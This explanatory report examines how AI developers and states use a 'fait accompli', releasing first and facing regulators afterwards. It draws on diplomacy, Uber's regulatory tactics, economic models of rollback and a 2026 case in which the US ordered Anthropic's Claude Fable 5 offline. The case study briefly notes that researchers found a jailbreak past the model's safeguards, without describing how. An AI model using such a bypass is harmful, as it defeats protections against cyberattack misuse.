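# Releasing AI First and Facing the Regulator Afterwards: Fait Accompli by Developers and States

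## What a fait accompli is and how it works against a regulator

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a step that one side takes on its own, expecting the other to find it easier to accept than to reverse. The term comes from diplomacy and war. In the standard case, a state occupies a strip of disputed land and waits to see whether its neighbour will fight to get it back. A company can do something similar to a regulator by launching a product before the regulator has approved it and gathering customers. The regulator must then choose between tolerating the product and taking it away from people who now rely on it.

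Developers have put AI models into public use while legislatures were still drafting rules for them, and armed forces have fielded AI systems while diplomats were still discussing limits. A government can therefore carry out a fait accompli or be confronted with one. Here, "regulator" means any body with authority to permit, restrict or undo a deployment, whether an agency, a legislature, a court or states negotiating a treaty. A rollback is the withdrawal or restriction of a system already in use, and the rollback cost is the disruption to users, litigation and political opposition that the regulator faces as a result.

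A fait accompli does not have to be illegal. A developer can present one by releasing a model before any rule requires approval, if it expects the release to determine what the later rule will allow.

### The idea in international relations

The economist Thomas Schelling laid the groundwork for understanding the fait accompli in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", separates taking from bargaining. A country with enough strength can simply take what it wants. Otherwise it has to bargain, which means making its enemy prefer an outcome that the country can accept. A fait accompli mixes the two, because the state takes land by force but keeps it only if the other side decides not to fight for it. In the next chapter, "The Art of Commitment", Schelling argues that the advantage comes from the order of moves. The side that arranges the situation to suit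 itself leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, and Schelling observes that many territories are not worth a war.

The seizure also shifts the burden of starting a fight from the occupier to the victim. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on states that expand in small steps to avoid a major war, takes this point from the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that "the former defender is now the potential challenger". Physical changes strengthen the effect, since a fortification that only an assault can remove makes reversing the seizure worse for the victim than accepting it.

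Ahmer Tarar modelled the manoeuvre formally in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016). War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence and strategy, summarises his explanation as a commitment problem, in which both sides could gain from a promise that one of them would later have reason to break. Land disputes are prone to this problem. If a state can seize a piece of land so small that its neighbour would rather lose it than fight, the neighbour has little reason to trust the state's promise to leave the border alone, and nobody can enforce that promise.

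Daniel Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts how often states have used the method. It defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state imposes at an adversary's expense, hoping to get away with it because the adversary would sooner relent than escalate. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), a summary for general readers in The National Interest, reports that by Altman's count, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times from 1918 to 2016, while 13 public threats induced a state to hand territory over. The comparison omits threats made in private and does not give the odds that a particular seizure will last. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 but lost them within three months because Britain was willing to send a naval expedition.

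The size of the seizure matters a great deal. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, says that states once started wars to conquer large areas, but since 1945 have more often seized a small region and then tried to avoid war. Altman's doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that red lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable to challengers. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman recommends deterrence and reversal over defence at the point of seizure, and warns that a clear declared policy is not a complete solution. He often prefers a tripwire, a small force whose loss would commit its government to respond.

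### The same steps against a regulator

Suppose a developer releases an AI tutor to schools in spring, while the education ministry is still deciding whether such products need approval. Nobody uses the tutor yet, so the ministry could impose almost any condition with little disruption. Over the summer, teachers plan courses around it, schools cancel their contracts for older software, and other firms build products on top of it. They now form a constituency, meaning the users, customers and suppliers who depend on a system and will oppose its withdrawal. By autumn, the ministry has evidence that the tutor misleads some pupils. It can accept the product, perhaps with a few conditions, or order a rollback and answer to the schools in the middle of term. Acting on the fault is now harder than it would have been in spring, though the fault itself hasn't changed.

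The ministry has also lost the chance to require tests before any pupil uses the tutor, and a rollback can't restore it. The developer's bet succeeds if the burden of a rollback outweighs the harm it would still prevent. A small model can make this condition precise.

The analogy with land is imperfect because the ministry in the example has more options than a state that has lost territory. Such a state usually has to fight to get the land back, because no authority stands above both sides. A regulator has authority over the firm. It can fine the company, order a withdrawal or prosecute managers, and courts will enforce the order. It can also choose a response between accepting the release and banning it, such as setting a deadline, imposing an age limit or restricting the product to certain customers.

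Developers and regulators also deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that embarrasses an agency this year may need its approval or contracts next year. Other developers are watching too, and yielding once encourages further launches, so the agency has a reason to reverse a release even when the single case is hardly worth the trouble. But repetition can also help the developer, because a company that releases often learns which steps bring no response and can then advance in small steps.

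The firm also has an advantage because a rollback would mainly hurt users, who did nothing wrong and who vote, whereas a state that chooses to fight a war bears the burden itself. For that reason alone, a company without any means of force can deter a regulator. The regulator may not be an adversary, and if it would have approved the product anyway, it concedes nothing by accepting the release. The original idea of a fait accompli fits best where states are negotiating a treaty, since no one can easily force a government to give up a weapon it already has.

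### Regulatory entrepreneurship and Uber

Pollman and Barry (2017) describe the business version of this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, their term for ventures whose plans depend significantly on getting the law changed. Most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal and profitable, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur enters the market knowing that the business needs a different law, or at least a credible prospect that the authorities won't enforce the current one.

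The first draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses the ride-hailing company Uber as its main example. Many cities required taxis to hold scarce licences and charge prescribed fares, and ten years earlier many observers would have called Uber's business legally doubtful at best. Transit regulators in San Francisco, its first city, reportedly sent it a cease-and-desist demand, which it ignored. It cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 per cent and made up the difference to its drivers, in effect subsidising its passengers. Commentators at the time thought the purpose was to grow "too big to ban".

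When regulators did act, Uber enlisted its customers against them. After Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop operating in the state, Uber sent customers there the responsible official's contact details, and hundreds wrote within a few days. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. In New York, where Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the service, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that always showed a twenty-five-minute wait, purportedly the result of his plan. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, at least for a while. The method did not always work. In Paris, Uber kept paying its drivers' fines after a new law made its UberPop service illegal, and its executives ended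 up in court.

Barry and Pollman give conditions under which such a strategy tends to succeed, some of which concern the business. The business must be able to add users quickly and at little extra cost. It needs frequent contact with its users and some knowledge of who they are, so that it can call on the right people at the right time. It also helps to appeal to both affluent people, whose preferences weigh more with American legislators, and people of modest means, whose stories are more persuasive in advertisements.

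Success depends just as much on which law is at stake. A company can treat a modest fine as an expense, but the prospect of prison deters managers, and mobile-payment firms have been warier where unlicensed money transfer is a felony. Local and state rules give way more easily than national ones because a company can choose where to fight and use its presence in one place to put pressure on the next. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs, until the mayor complained that it had surrounded the city. A large number of users also sways elected politicians more than it sways judges. The copyright suit against Napster, a music-sharing service, brought it publicity and more users, but it still lost in federal court and went bankrupt.

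A popular AI service meets the business conditions about as well as Uber did. The legal conditions are less favourable where a national government or the European Union sets the rules, because a developer cannot so easily win favourable rules one city at a time.

Scholars disagree about whether this is bad. Barry and Pollman think regulatory entrepreneurs can sometimes dislodge laws that enrich a small group at everyone else's expense, though they expect the companies to pursue their own interests. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more favourable and finds overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in such conduct. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter followed Uber through American cities, state legislatures and courts. They concluded that existing models of regulation did not fit what they saw, and coined the term "disruptive regulation"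 to describe it.

### Strategy and drift

A regulator can end up in the same position without anyone having planned it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, because nobody yet knows enough about a new technology's effects to say what needs controlling (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once the effects are clear, the economy and people's habits have grown around the technology, which makes it harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains this difficulty by the constituencies that gather around a technology and obstruct control because they have an interest in its continuing.

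Collingridge's argument does not require anyone to plan the outcome. In drift, the developer releases its product for ordinary commercial reasons, and dependence builds up while the law lags behind. In a deliberate fait accompli, the developer counts on that dependence to limit what the regulator will do. The regulator's options may be equally narrow in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from the result alone which one occurred.

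Intent is hard to establish from outside, as Barry and Pollman concede when they discuss whether particular companies broke the law on purpose. The best evidence is a business plan, a message to investors or an internal memo that describes the size of the user base as protection against a ban. The next best is timing. A launch that a company brings forward to beat a vote or a compliance deadline points to strategy, although a launch that responds to a competitor's product can have much the same timing. The test is whether the company would have released the same thing on the same day if no rule had been in prospect.

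Spending that makes political sense but little commercial sense is also evidence of a deliberate strategy. Uber's fare cuts are weak evidence, because a company that wanted only market share might have cut fares too. The "de Blasio" button is much stronger evidence, since it sold no rides. But Uber built the button after the mayor had moved against it, so it is better evidence of how the company defended its position than of why it entered New York. Some cases begin without a plan and become deliberate only when the regulator objects.

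A developer that consults the regulator beforehand, releases in stages or builds in a practical way to withdraw the product makes a rollback easier, which suggests that it isn't trying to prevent one.

A penalty for moving first gives a company that plans to corner the regulator a reason to reconsider, but it does little about drift, where nobody has such a plan. Collingridge's own answer was corrigibility, meaning that society should prefer technologies it can still correct after discovering a mistake. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reread his work in light of present-day worries about responsibility and accountability in innovation. How correctable an AI model remains depends heavily on the form in which its developer deploys it.

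### Four ways to deploy a model

A developer can keep a model for its own use, give it to a few customers, offer the public access to it through servers, or publish its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves).

| Way of deploying | Who can use the model | What a rollback involves | What a regulator sees unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Only the company that built it | The company stops using it; no customers lose access | Very little |
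| Limited release | Selected customers, often as the first stage of a wider release | The developer ends access for a known list of customers | The release, if the developer announces it; seldom the uses |
| Hosted model | The public or paying customers, through servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs | The operator cuts off access, and everyone who relies on the model feels it | The product itself, which officials can try; the operator holds the records of use |
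| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Websites can remove the files, but existing copies go on working | The release itself; hardly anything that people do with the copies |

Two properties, reversibility and rollback cost, sum up the differences. Reversibility is the share of a deployment's remaining harm that a rollback would still prevent. It is high for a hosted model, because cutting access ends most further use, although nobody can recall what users have already made with it. It can be close to zero for an open-weight model if its dangerous uses require only a copy of the weights. A highly reversible deployment can still have a high rollback cost. Uber could have switched off its app in Virginia in an afternoon, so its launch there was almost fully reversible, but the state still found reversal too politically difficult. A government might ban an open-weight release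 with only modest political difficulty and achieve very little.

Observability is how likely a regulator is to learn that a system is in use, by whom and with what effects. A deployment can reveal one of these while concealing the others. For instance, an open-weight model is released publicly, but its users may be anonymous.

A fait accompli works differently when the deployment is hard to observe. Uber's customers could put pressure on Virginia only because the service was publicly known. A company that deploys a model in secret can't force the regulator to choose between accepting and reversing the deployment until somebody finds out. In the meantime the company can reorganise its work around the model, which may already be hard to give up by the time the regulator hears of it.

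## When releasing first pays: a model with numbers

A developer has a reason to release a product without waiting for approval if it expects to gain more that way. That gain depends on how the regulator will react once the product has users, so a model of the decision has to include both the developer and the regulator. The model below was built for this report and uses invented numbers to show which quantities matter and how they interact.

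### The developer's choice

Suppose that a product, if left alone, would bring its developer a gain of B. A developer that releases without permission faces two possible outcomes. The regulator may leave the product on the market, and then the developer collects all of B. Or the regulator may order a rollback. The developer then keeps only b, the gain it made before the order, and pays a penalty F. Call the chance of a rollback x. It is the chance that the regulator detects the release multiplied by the chance that, having detected it, the regulator orders a rollback. On average, releasing first yields

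(1 − x)B + x(b − F).

A developer that waits gets approval with probability q. Approval takes time, during which rivals win customers and the product ages, so only a share δ of the full gain B is left by the time the developer can release. The expected gain from waiting is therefore qδB.

Let B = 100, b = 10, F = 40, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. Releasing first is worth 100 − 130x, because a rollback turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 30. Releasing first is therefore the better choice when x is below 55/130, or about 0.42. If the regulator is certain to notice the release, the developer will wait only if it thinks a rollback is at least 42 per cent likely. If the regulator notices half of such releases, it has to order a rollback in about 85 per cent of the cases it finds to make the developer wait.

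With a penalty of 100 instead of 40, the limit falls to about 0.29. In general, the limit is B(1 − qδ) / (B − b + F). Heavier penalties are a poor substitute for detection. Deterring a developer that puts x at 0.2 takes a penalty of 185, nearly twice the most the product could earn, and at x = 0.1 it takes 460. Losing the product is also a deterrent, so even with no penalty the developer in this example would wait if x were above 0.61.

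The limit also depends on how often the regulator grants approval. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, waiting is worth 81 and the limit drops to about 0.15, so even weak enforcement is enough to make waiting the better choice. If q falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 0.7. A regulator that refuses most applications thus needs much stronger enforcement than one that grants most of them, because a developer with little hope of permission gives up little by not asking for it. Faster decisions help less in this example, since even an instant one (δ = 1) would lower the limit only to about 0.38.

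The formula leaves out some things that would change the result. A developer might still apply for approval after a rollback, which would make releasing first more attractive. It might also lose goodwill that it needs for its next product, which would have the same effect as a larger F. The penalty here applies only when the regulator orders a rollback. If the regulator always notices unapproved releases but never withdraws one, x is zero and the developer releases. If the same regulator could fine the developer 60 for the unapproved release itself and leave the product in place, releasing would yield 40 and the developer would wait. Users would have little reason to fight such a fine, because they would keep the product.

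### The regulator's choice

Now suppose the product is out and has s million users. If it stays, it will do further harm of h per million users. A rollback prevents a share r of that harm, where r is the product's reversibility. The rollback cost has one part, k, that is the same for every million users, such as the trouble of switching to something else. It has another part, m, that grows with the square of the number of users. The regulator should order a rollback if

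r·h·s > k·s + m·s².

This example uses h = 2, k = 0.5 and m = 0.02, with harm and cost in the same units. The table shows how much harm a rollback would prevent at three levels of reversibility.

| Users | Rollback cost | Harm prevented, r = 1 | Harm prevented, r = 0.5 | Harm prevented, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 25 million | 25 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 50 million | 75 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
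| 75 million | 150 | 150 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 100 million | 250 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

Dividing the inequality by s shows that a rollback is worthwhile as long as s is below (r·h − k)/m. That limit is 75 million users with full reversibility and 25 million with r = 0.5, so halving reversibility lowers it by two-thirds. With r = 0.25 a rollback is never worthwhile, because the harm it prevents per million users only equals k, before counting the squared cost. A hosted model would usually have r near 1, but an open-weight model can have r of 0.25 or lower, in which case its developer is safe from a rollback even with few users.

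Scale constrains a regulator only if the cost of a rollback grows faster than the harm the rollback would prevent, so the argument about scale depends on the squared term. If m is zero, the condition becomes r·h > k, which doesn't include the number of users. A regulator willing to withdraw a product from one million people would then also withdraw it from a hundred million, because harm and cost would both have grown a hundredfold.

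Political resistance to withdrawal probably often grows faster than the number of users, since a large constituency can organise in ways that a small one can't. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes politics as a battle between interest groups and observes that an industry gains standing as it grows in the market. But preventable harm can also grow faster than the number of users, as when a flaw lets criminals attack every customer at once or false information spreads from one user to the next. If the harm has its own squared term, and the part of it that a rollback would prevent is larger than m, growth strengthens the case for withdrawal.

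As in Collingridge's dilemma, regulators seldom know h when they have to decide, and a rollback becomes harder to justify as the number of users grows. Rearranging the inequality shows that a rollback makes sense only if regulators believe h exceeds (k + m·s)/r. For a fully reversible product, this threshold is 0.7 per million users when there are 10 million users, 1.5 at 50 million and 2.5 at 100 million.

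The 75-million limit also assumes that the regulator must withdraw the product from everybody or nobody. Suppose it can cut off half of 100 million users, perhaps by barring the product from schools or setting an age limit. That prevents harm of 100 at a cost of 75, whereas a complete rollback would prevent 200 at a cost of 250. The calculation somewhat understates the regulator's cost, because users who keep their access may also protest, fearing they are next. Still, a regulator that can take partial measures is harder to force into accepting a release than the simple inequality implies.

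### Speed, secrecy and the chance of a rollback

The regulator's inequality helps determine the developer's x. Suppose the regulator is certain to notice a release and will order a rollback if it reaches a decision while a rollback is still worthwhile. If the product is fully reversible, the regulator has until the service reaches 75 million users. If the developer puts the chance of a decision by then at 60 per cent, x is 0.6 and waiting is better. If reversibility is only 0.5, the regulator has until 25 million users, which a popular service reaches much sooner. The developer might then put the chance of a decision in time at 25 per cent, and releasing first is better even with the penalty of 100. Rapid growth therefore helps the developer beyond the extra sales, because it leaves the regulator less time to act.

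Secrecy has two opposing effects on x. It lowers the chance of detection, but it also means that nobody will defend the system. If the regulator discovers it, no customers write to the minister and no other firm's business collapses, so the squared part of the rollback cost almost disappears. A rollback is then worthwhile at any scale if the product is reversible enough.

The regulator is certain to detect a public launch but has only a 0.4 chance of ordering a rollback, so x is 0.4. That is just low enough for releasing to be worthwhile when the penalty is 40. The regulator has a 0.3 chance of detecting a secret deployment but would then almost certainly order a rollback, say with a chance of 0.9, so x is 0.27. Secrecy helps this developer as long as the chance of detection stays below about 0.44, but a leak or an accident could quickly raise it above that.

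Secrecy also reduces the gain, because a company can't advertise a product it is hiding. If hiding it cut the full gain from 100 to 60, secret use would yield about 36, less than the 45 from waiting for approval. The exception is a model that is valuable mainly for the company's own work, since that value doesn't depend on customers.

Observability can also be uneven, so that everyone knows about a product's users but no one knows about the harm it causes. Those users would resist a rollback, and the regulator would lack the evidence to justify one. In that case, requiring developers to report incidents would help the regulator more than requiring them to report how many people use the product.

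### Threats a regulator will carry out

Suppose a regulator announces that it will withdraw every unapproved product, however many people use it. A developer releases one anyway and gains 100 million users. Withdrawing the product would now cause a loss of 250 and prevent harm of 200, so the regulator would rather leave it on the market. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the policymaker will still want to carry it out when the time comes to act. This threat is not time-consistent, and a developer able to do the same arithmetic will ignore it.

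A threat to withdraw any unapproved product that passes 20 million users is more credible. If the release is fully reversible, a rollback at that point costs 18 and prevents harm of 40, so the regulator gains by going through with it, provided it learns the number of users in time. The regulator's concern for its reputation can also make the broader threat credible. Carrying out that threat in the example costs 50 more than the harm it prevents, but the regulator should still act if giving way would invite further releases that together do more than 50 of harm. A government can also leave the decision to a body that users can't vote out, such as a court, though the users will still bear the disruption.

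### A speed limit for technology

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a rule that acts before the number of users becomes a problem. In their model, a regulator doesn't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful, and it faces a better-informed firm. Compared with society, the firm gains disproportionately if the technology turns out well, or bears too little of the harm if it turns out badly. In each period the firm chooses how far to scale up the technology, through further development or wider deployment, and it can never scale back down.

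There are two ways to learn about the technology, by doing and by waiting. Learning by doing means scaling up, which reveals effects that a small trial would miss. Learning by waiting means letting time pass at a given scale. If a side effect appears only after a year of use, for example, adding users in the first month won't reveal it any sooner. Scaling up risks spreading something dangerous that can't be recalled, while waiting postpones whatever benefits the technology has.

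Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that can rise from period to period. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it has learned so far. The firm faces no penalty at or below the cap and an infinite penalty above it, which is equivalent to a ban. For the AI tutor in the earlier example, a ministry might allow 50 schools in the first term, then 500 in the second if the results were reassuring. If they were not, the cap would stay at 50.

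They prove two theorems about this cap. The first is that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits that the regulator could base on its own information gives society a better guaranteed result. The guaranteed result is the worst one across everything the firm might learn and every appetite for risk the model allows it.

If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than if it ran the technology itself, and the cap reproduces that outcome. A firm that knows more may choose to stay below the cap, perhaps because it has seen something discouraging or wants to wait for news before taking a step it can't undo. Since the firm is less worried about harm than society is, anything that makes it hold back is also a good reason for society to want it to. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the outcome the cap guarantees. This argument assumes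 that the firm is keener than society to scale up, so it doesn't cover a company that holds back a useful product to protect sales of an older one.

The second theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would not want to replace it later. Any other rule with the same guarantee must set the same cap, so it can differ only in what the firm pays below the cap. If those payments fall as the firm scales up, the firm has an incentive to continue when bad news should have stopped it. The regulator would later want to remove that incentive, so such a rule isn't time-consistent.

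Koh and Sanguanmoo name three ways in which a policy can fail to be time-consistent. The firm may change its behaviour to get a softer rule, much as shoppers put off buying when they know the shop will end up cutting its prices. Over time, the regulator may rule out some of the possibilities that justified the policy. Or the technology may have reached a scale at which the regulator no longer wants to follow through, which is what a developer counts on when it attempts a fait accompli.

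All of this assumes that the regulator can see the scale of the technology and enforce the cap with an unlimited penalty. In the developer's inequality, an unlimited F deters any release as long as x is above zero. Real penalties are finite, and the example needed one of 460 at x = 0.1. If the regulator can't see a breach, x is zero and no penalty deters it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem shows that the regulator won't be tempted to abandon the cap, but not that it can impose it. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

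The seriousness of this gap depends on how the developer deploys the model. A developer that hosts its model can count users and close registration at the cap, but one that publishes the weights can do neither. A cap on open-weight models would therefore have to apply before publication.

Slower scaling also leaves more time to prepare safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time and safety is harder to achieve at a larger scale. They don't argue for an immediate slowdown, however. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a good deal.

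### Can deployment be reversed? Four other models

Other economists have asked how quickly society should adopt a technology whose harms it doesn't yet know, and much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether adoption can be reversed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), each sector of the economy can switch to a faster-improving technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, there is some probability that a sector already using it can't return to the old one. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, whose use may be impossible to undo even after it has clearly harmed learning.

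In their numerical example that probability is one half. The chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The best course is then to reach full adoption in about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Private firms adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage.

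In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the reason to wait depends entirely on irreversibility. Their condition for adoption multiplies the whole expected loss by the chance of being unable to switch back. If that chance were zero, a sector would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. They also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology.

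Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI. He treats reversible and irreversible adoption separately. To put numbers on his two-period model, suppose that adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 3 if the technology is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 45 per cent, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first.

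On those figures, full adoption in the first period brings an expected loss of 0.35 but reveals whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is reversible, society then drops a harmful technology and keeps a harmless one, which is worth 0.495 in expectation, so it is better to adopt at once. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption would bring the expected loss in both periods, so at the same odds of harm it is best not to adopt at all. At lower odds of harm, Gans finds that partial adoption can be worthwhile for what it reveals, even if it is irreversible.

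Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), assumes that development can't be undone, since people who have learned to build a bomb don't forget how. The firm learns privately as it develops, and the regulator doesn't know what it might learn. The regulator gets the best guarantee from a fixed fee and a hard quota, with no further tax below the quota. If the regulator learns too, the quota should change with its beliefs. A simple tax on each unit of development can work badly, because each month without bad news makes the firm slightly more hopeful, enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. The assumption that development can't be undone fits knowledge and published weights better than it fits a hosted service.

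Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume the opposite, that a release in the first period can be reversed in the second. In their model, the developer is more optimistic about harm than society is, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is. A tax on actual damage doesn't deter the developer enough, because the developer expects to pay little. A tax on expected damage would have to depend on what the developer believes, and the developer could pay less by pretending to be worried.

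They therefore recommend capping the number of users when the harm is uncertain enough, then fully approving the product or forcing its withdrawal once the results are in. They cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as an example of such testing. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator cannot use test results to decide on a withdrawal, so it should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

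The regulator in this model makes its second decision after seeing the results, without having bound itself beforehand. It can still easily stick to its plan because withdrawing the product costs it nothing (k and m, in the terms used above, are both zero). A small trial comes close to this case. In the illustrative model, a rollback at one million users costs 0.52 and prevents harm of 2, so keeping the trial small also protects the regulator's freedom to end it.

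Guerreiro and colleagues also consider limited liability, under which a company can't pay more than it has earned in the period. If the developer earns 10 before the rollback, this would cap F at 10 in its inequality and raise the limit on x from 0.42 to 0.55. A cap on users followed by a decision on approval still works in their model, because it doesn't rely on the developer's fear of having to pay. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt charges imposed after a disaster for a different reason. By then firms have already stopped using the technology wherever they can, so the tax would no longer change which technology anyone uses, and a government's promise to collect it may not be credible.

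## Claude Fable 5: released, ordered offline and restored, June to July 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, three days after its public launch. No law had required the company to ask permission before releasing it. The model was offline within hours of the order and back in under three weeks. The episode gives some idea of how quickly a government can undo a public release and what each side loses when it does.

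### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered a model of this class too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations, because no existing safeguards were good enough.

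Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, pieced together what happened next from interviews with people on various sides. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models too. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

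According to a source at Anthropic, the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down. Anthropic did not do so. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Mythos 5 also went offline, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Senior technical staff from the company were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because it had a short list of known users whom officials could approve. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 18 full days offline.

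### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of civilian technology with military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally does this through public rules. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

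Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

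The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. The rule doesn't count citizens and lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals, but it did cover many of Anthropic's employees and an unknown share of its users in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, with the order already in force, it had to disable both models for all customers.

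The letter restricted access for only some users, but the developer couldn't separate them from the rest, so it withdrew the model from everyone, including Americans whom the rule did not mention.

Officials may have intended to take Fable 5 off the market for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they did, and that they used export law knowing Anthropic could comply in no other way. Officials had asked the company to pull the model altogether before they sent the letter, which supports that reading. But they could also have chosen export law because it was the quickest tool they had.

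### Is using a hosted model an export?

The department's authority depended on the unsettled question of whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad, or a foreign national in the United States, types a prompt into Fable 5 and reads the answer.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things an export control might cover: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. Weights are the easiest fit because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would stop only the foreign employees who work with them directly. Answers are a less obvious fit. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such a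 tool might itself need a licence. A control on access would be the broadest and has the least support in existing law.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against the department in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one because it reveals nothing of the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Fable 5 users send requests over the internet and get replies without seeing the weights, architecture or code. If that isn't a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreign nationals' access inside the country.

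The department would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories do this. A determined user might therefore extract much of the model's value without obtaining the weights. The essay's answer is an analogy with ordinary software. The regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from one to something like its source code. The analogy is persuasive as a reading of the regulations, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

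Treating the answers as technology would avoid the dispute about release, since the user plainly receives them. But it would justify blocking only certain answers, and the letter named the two models rather than any category of answer. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would also need the premise that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the models from giving the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

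There are other signs that the law was a poor fit. The letter cited a provision on military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The administration had also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

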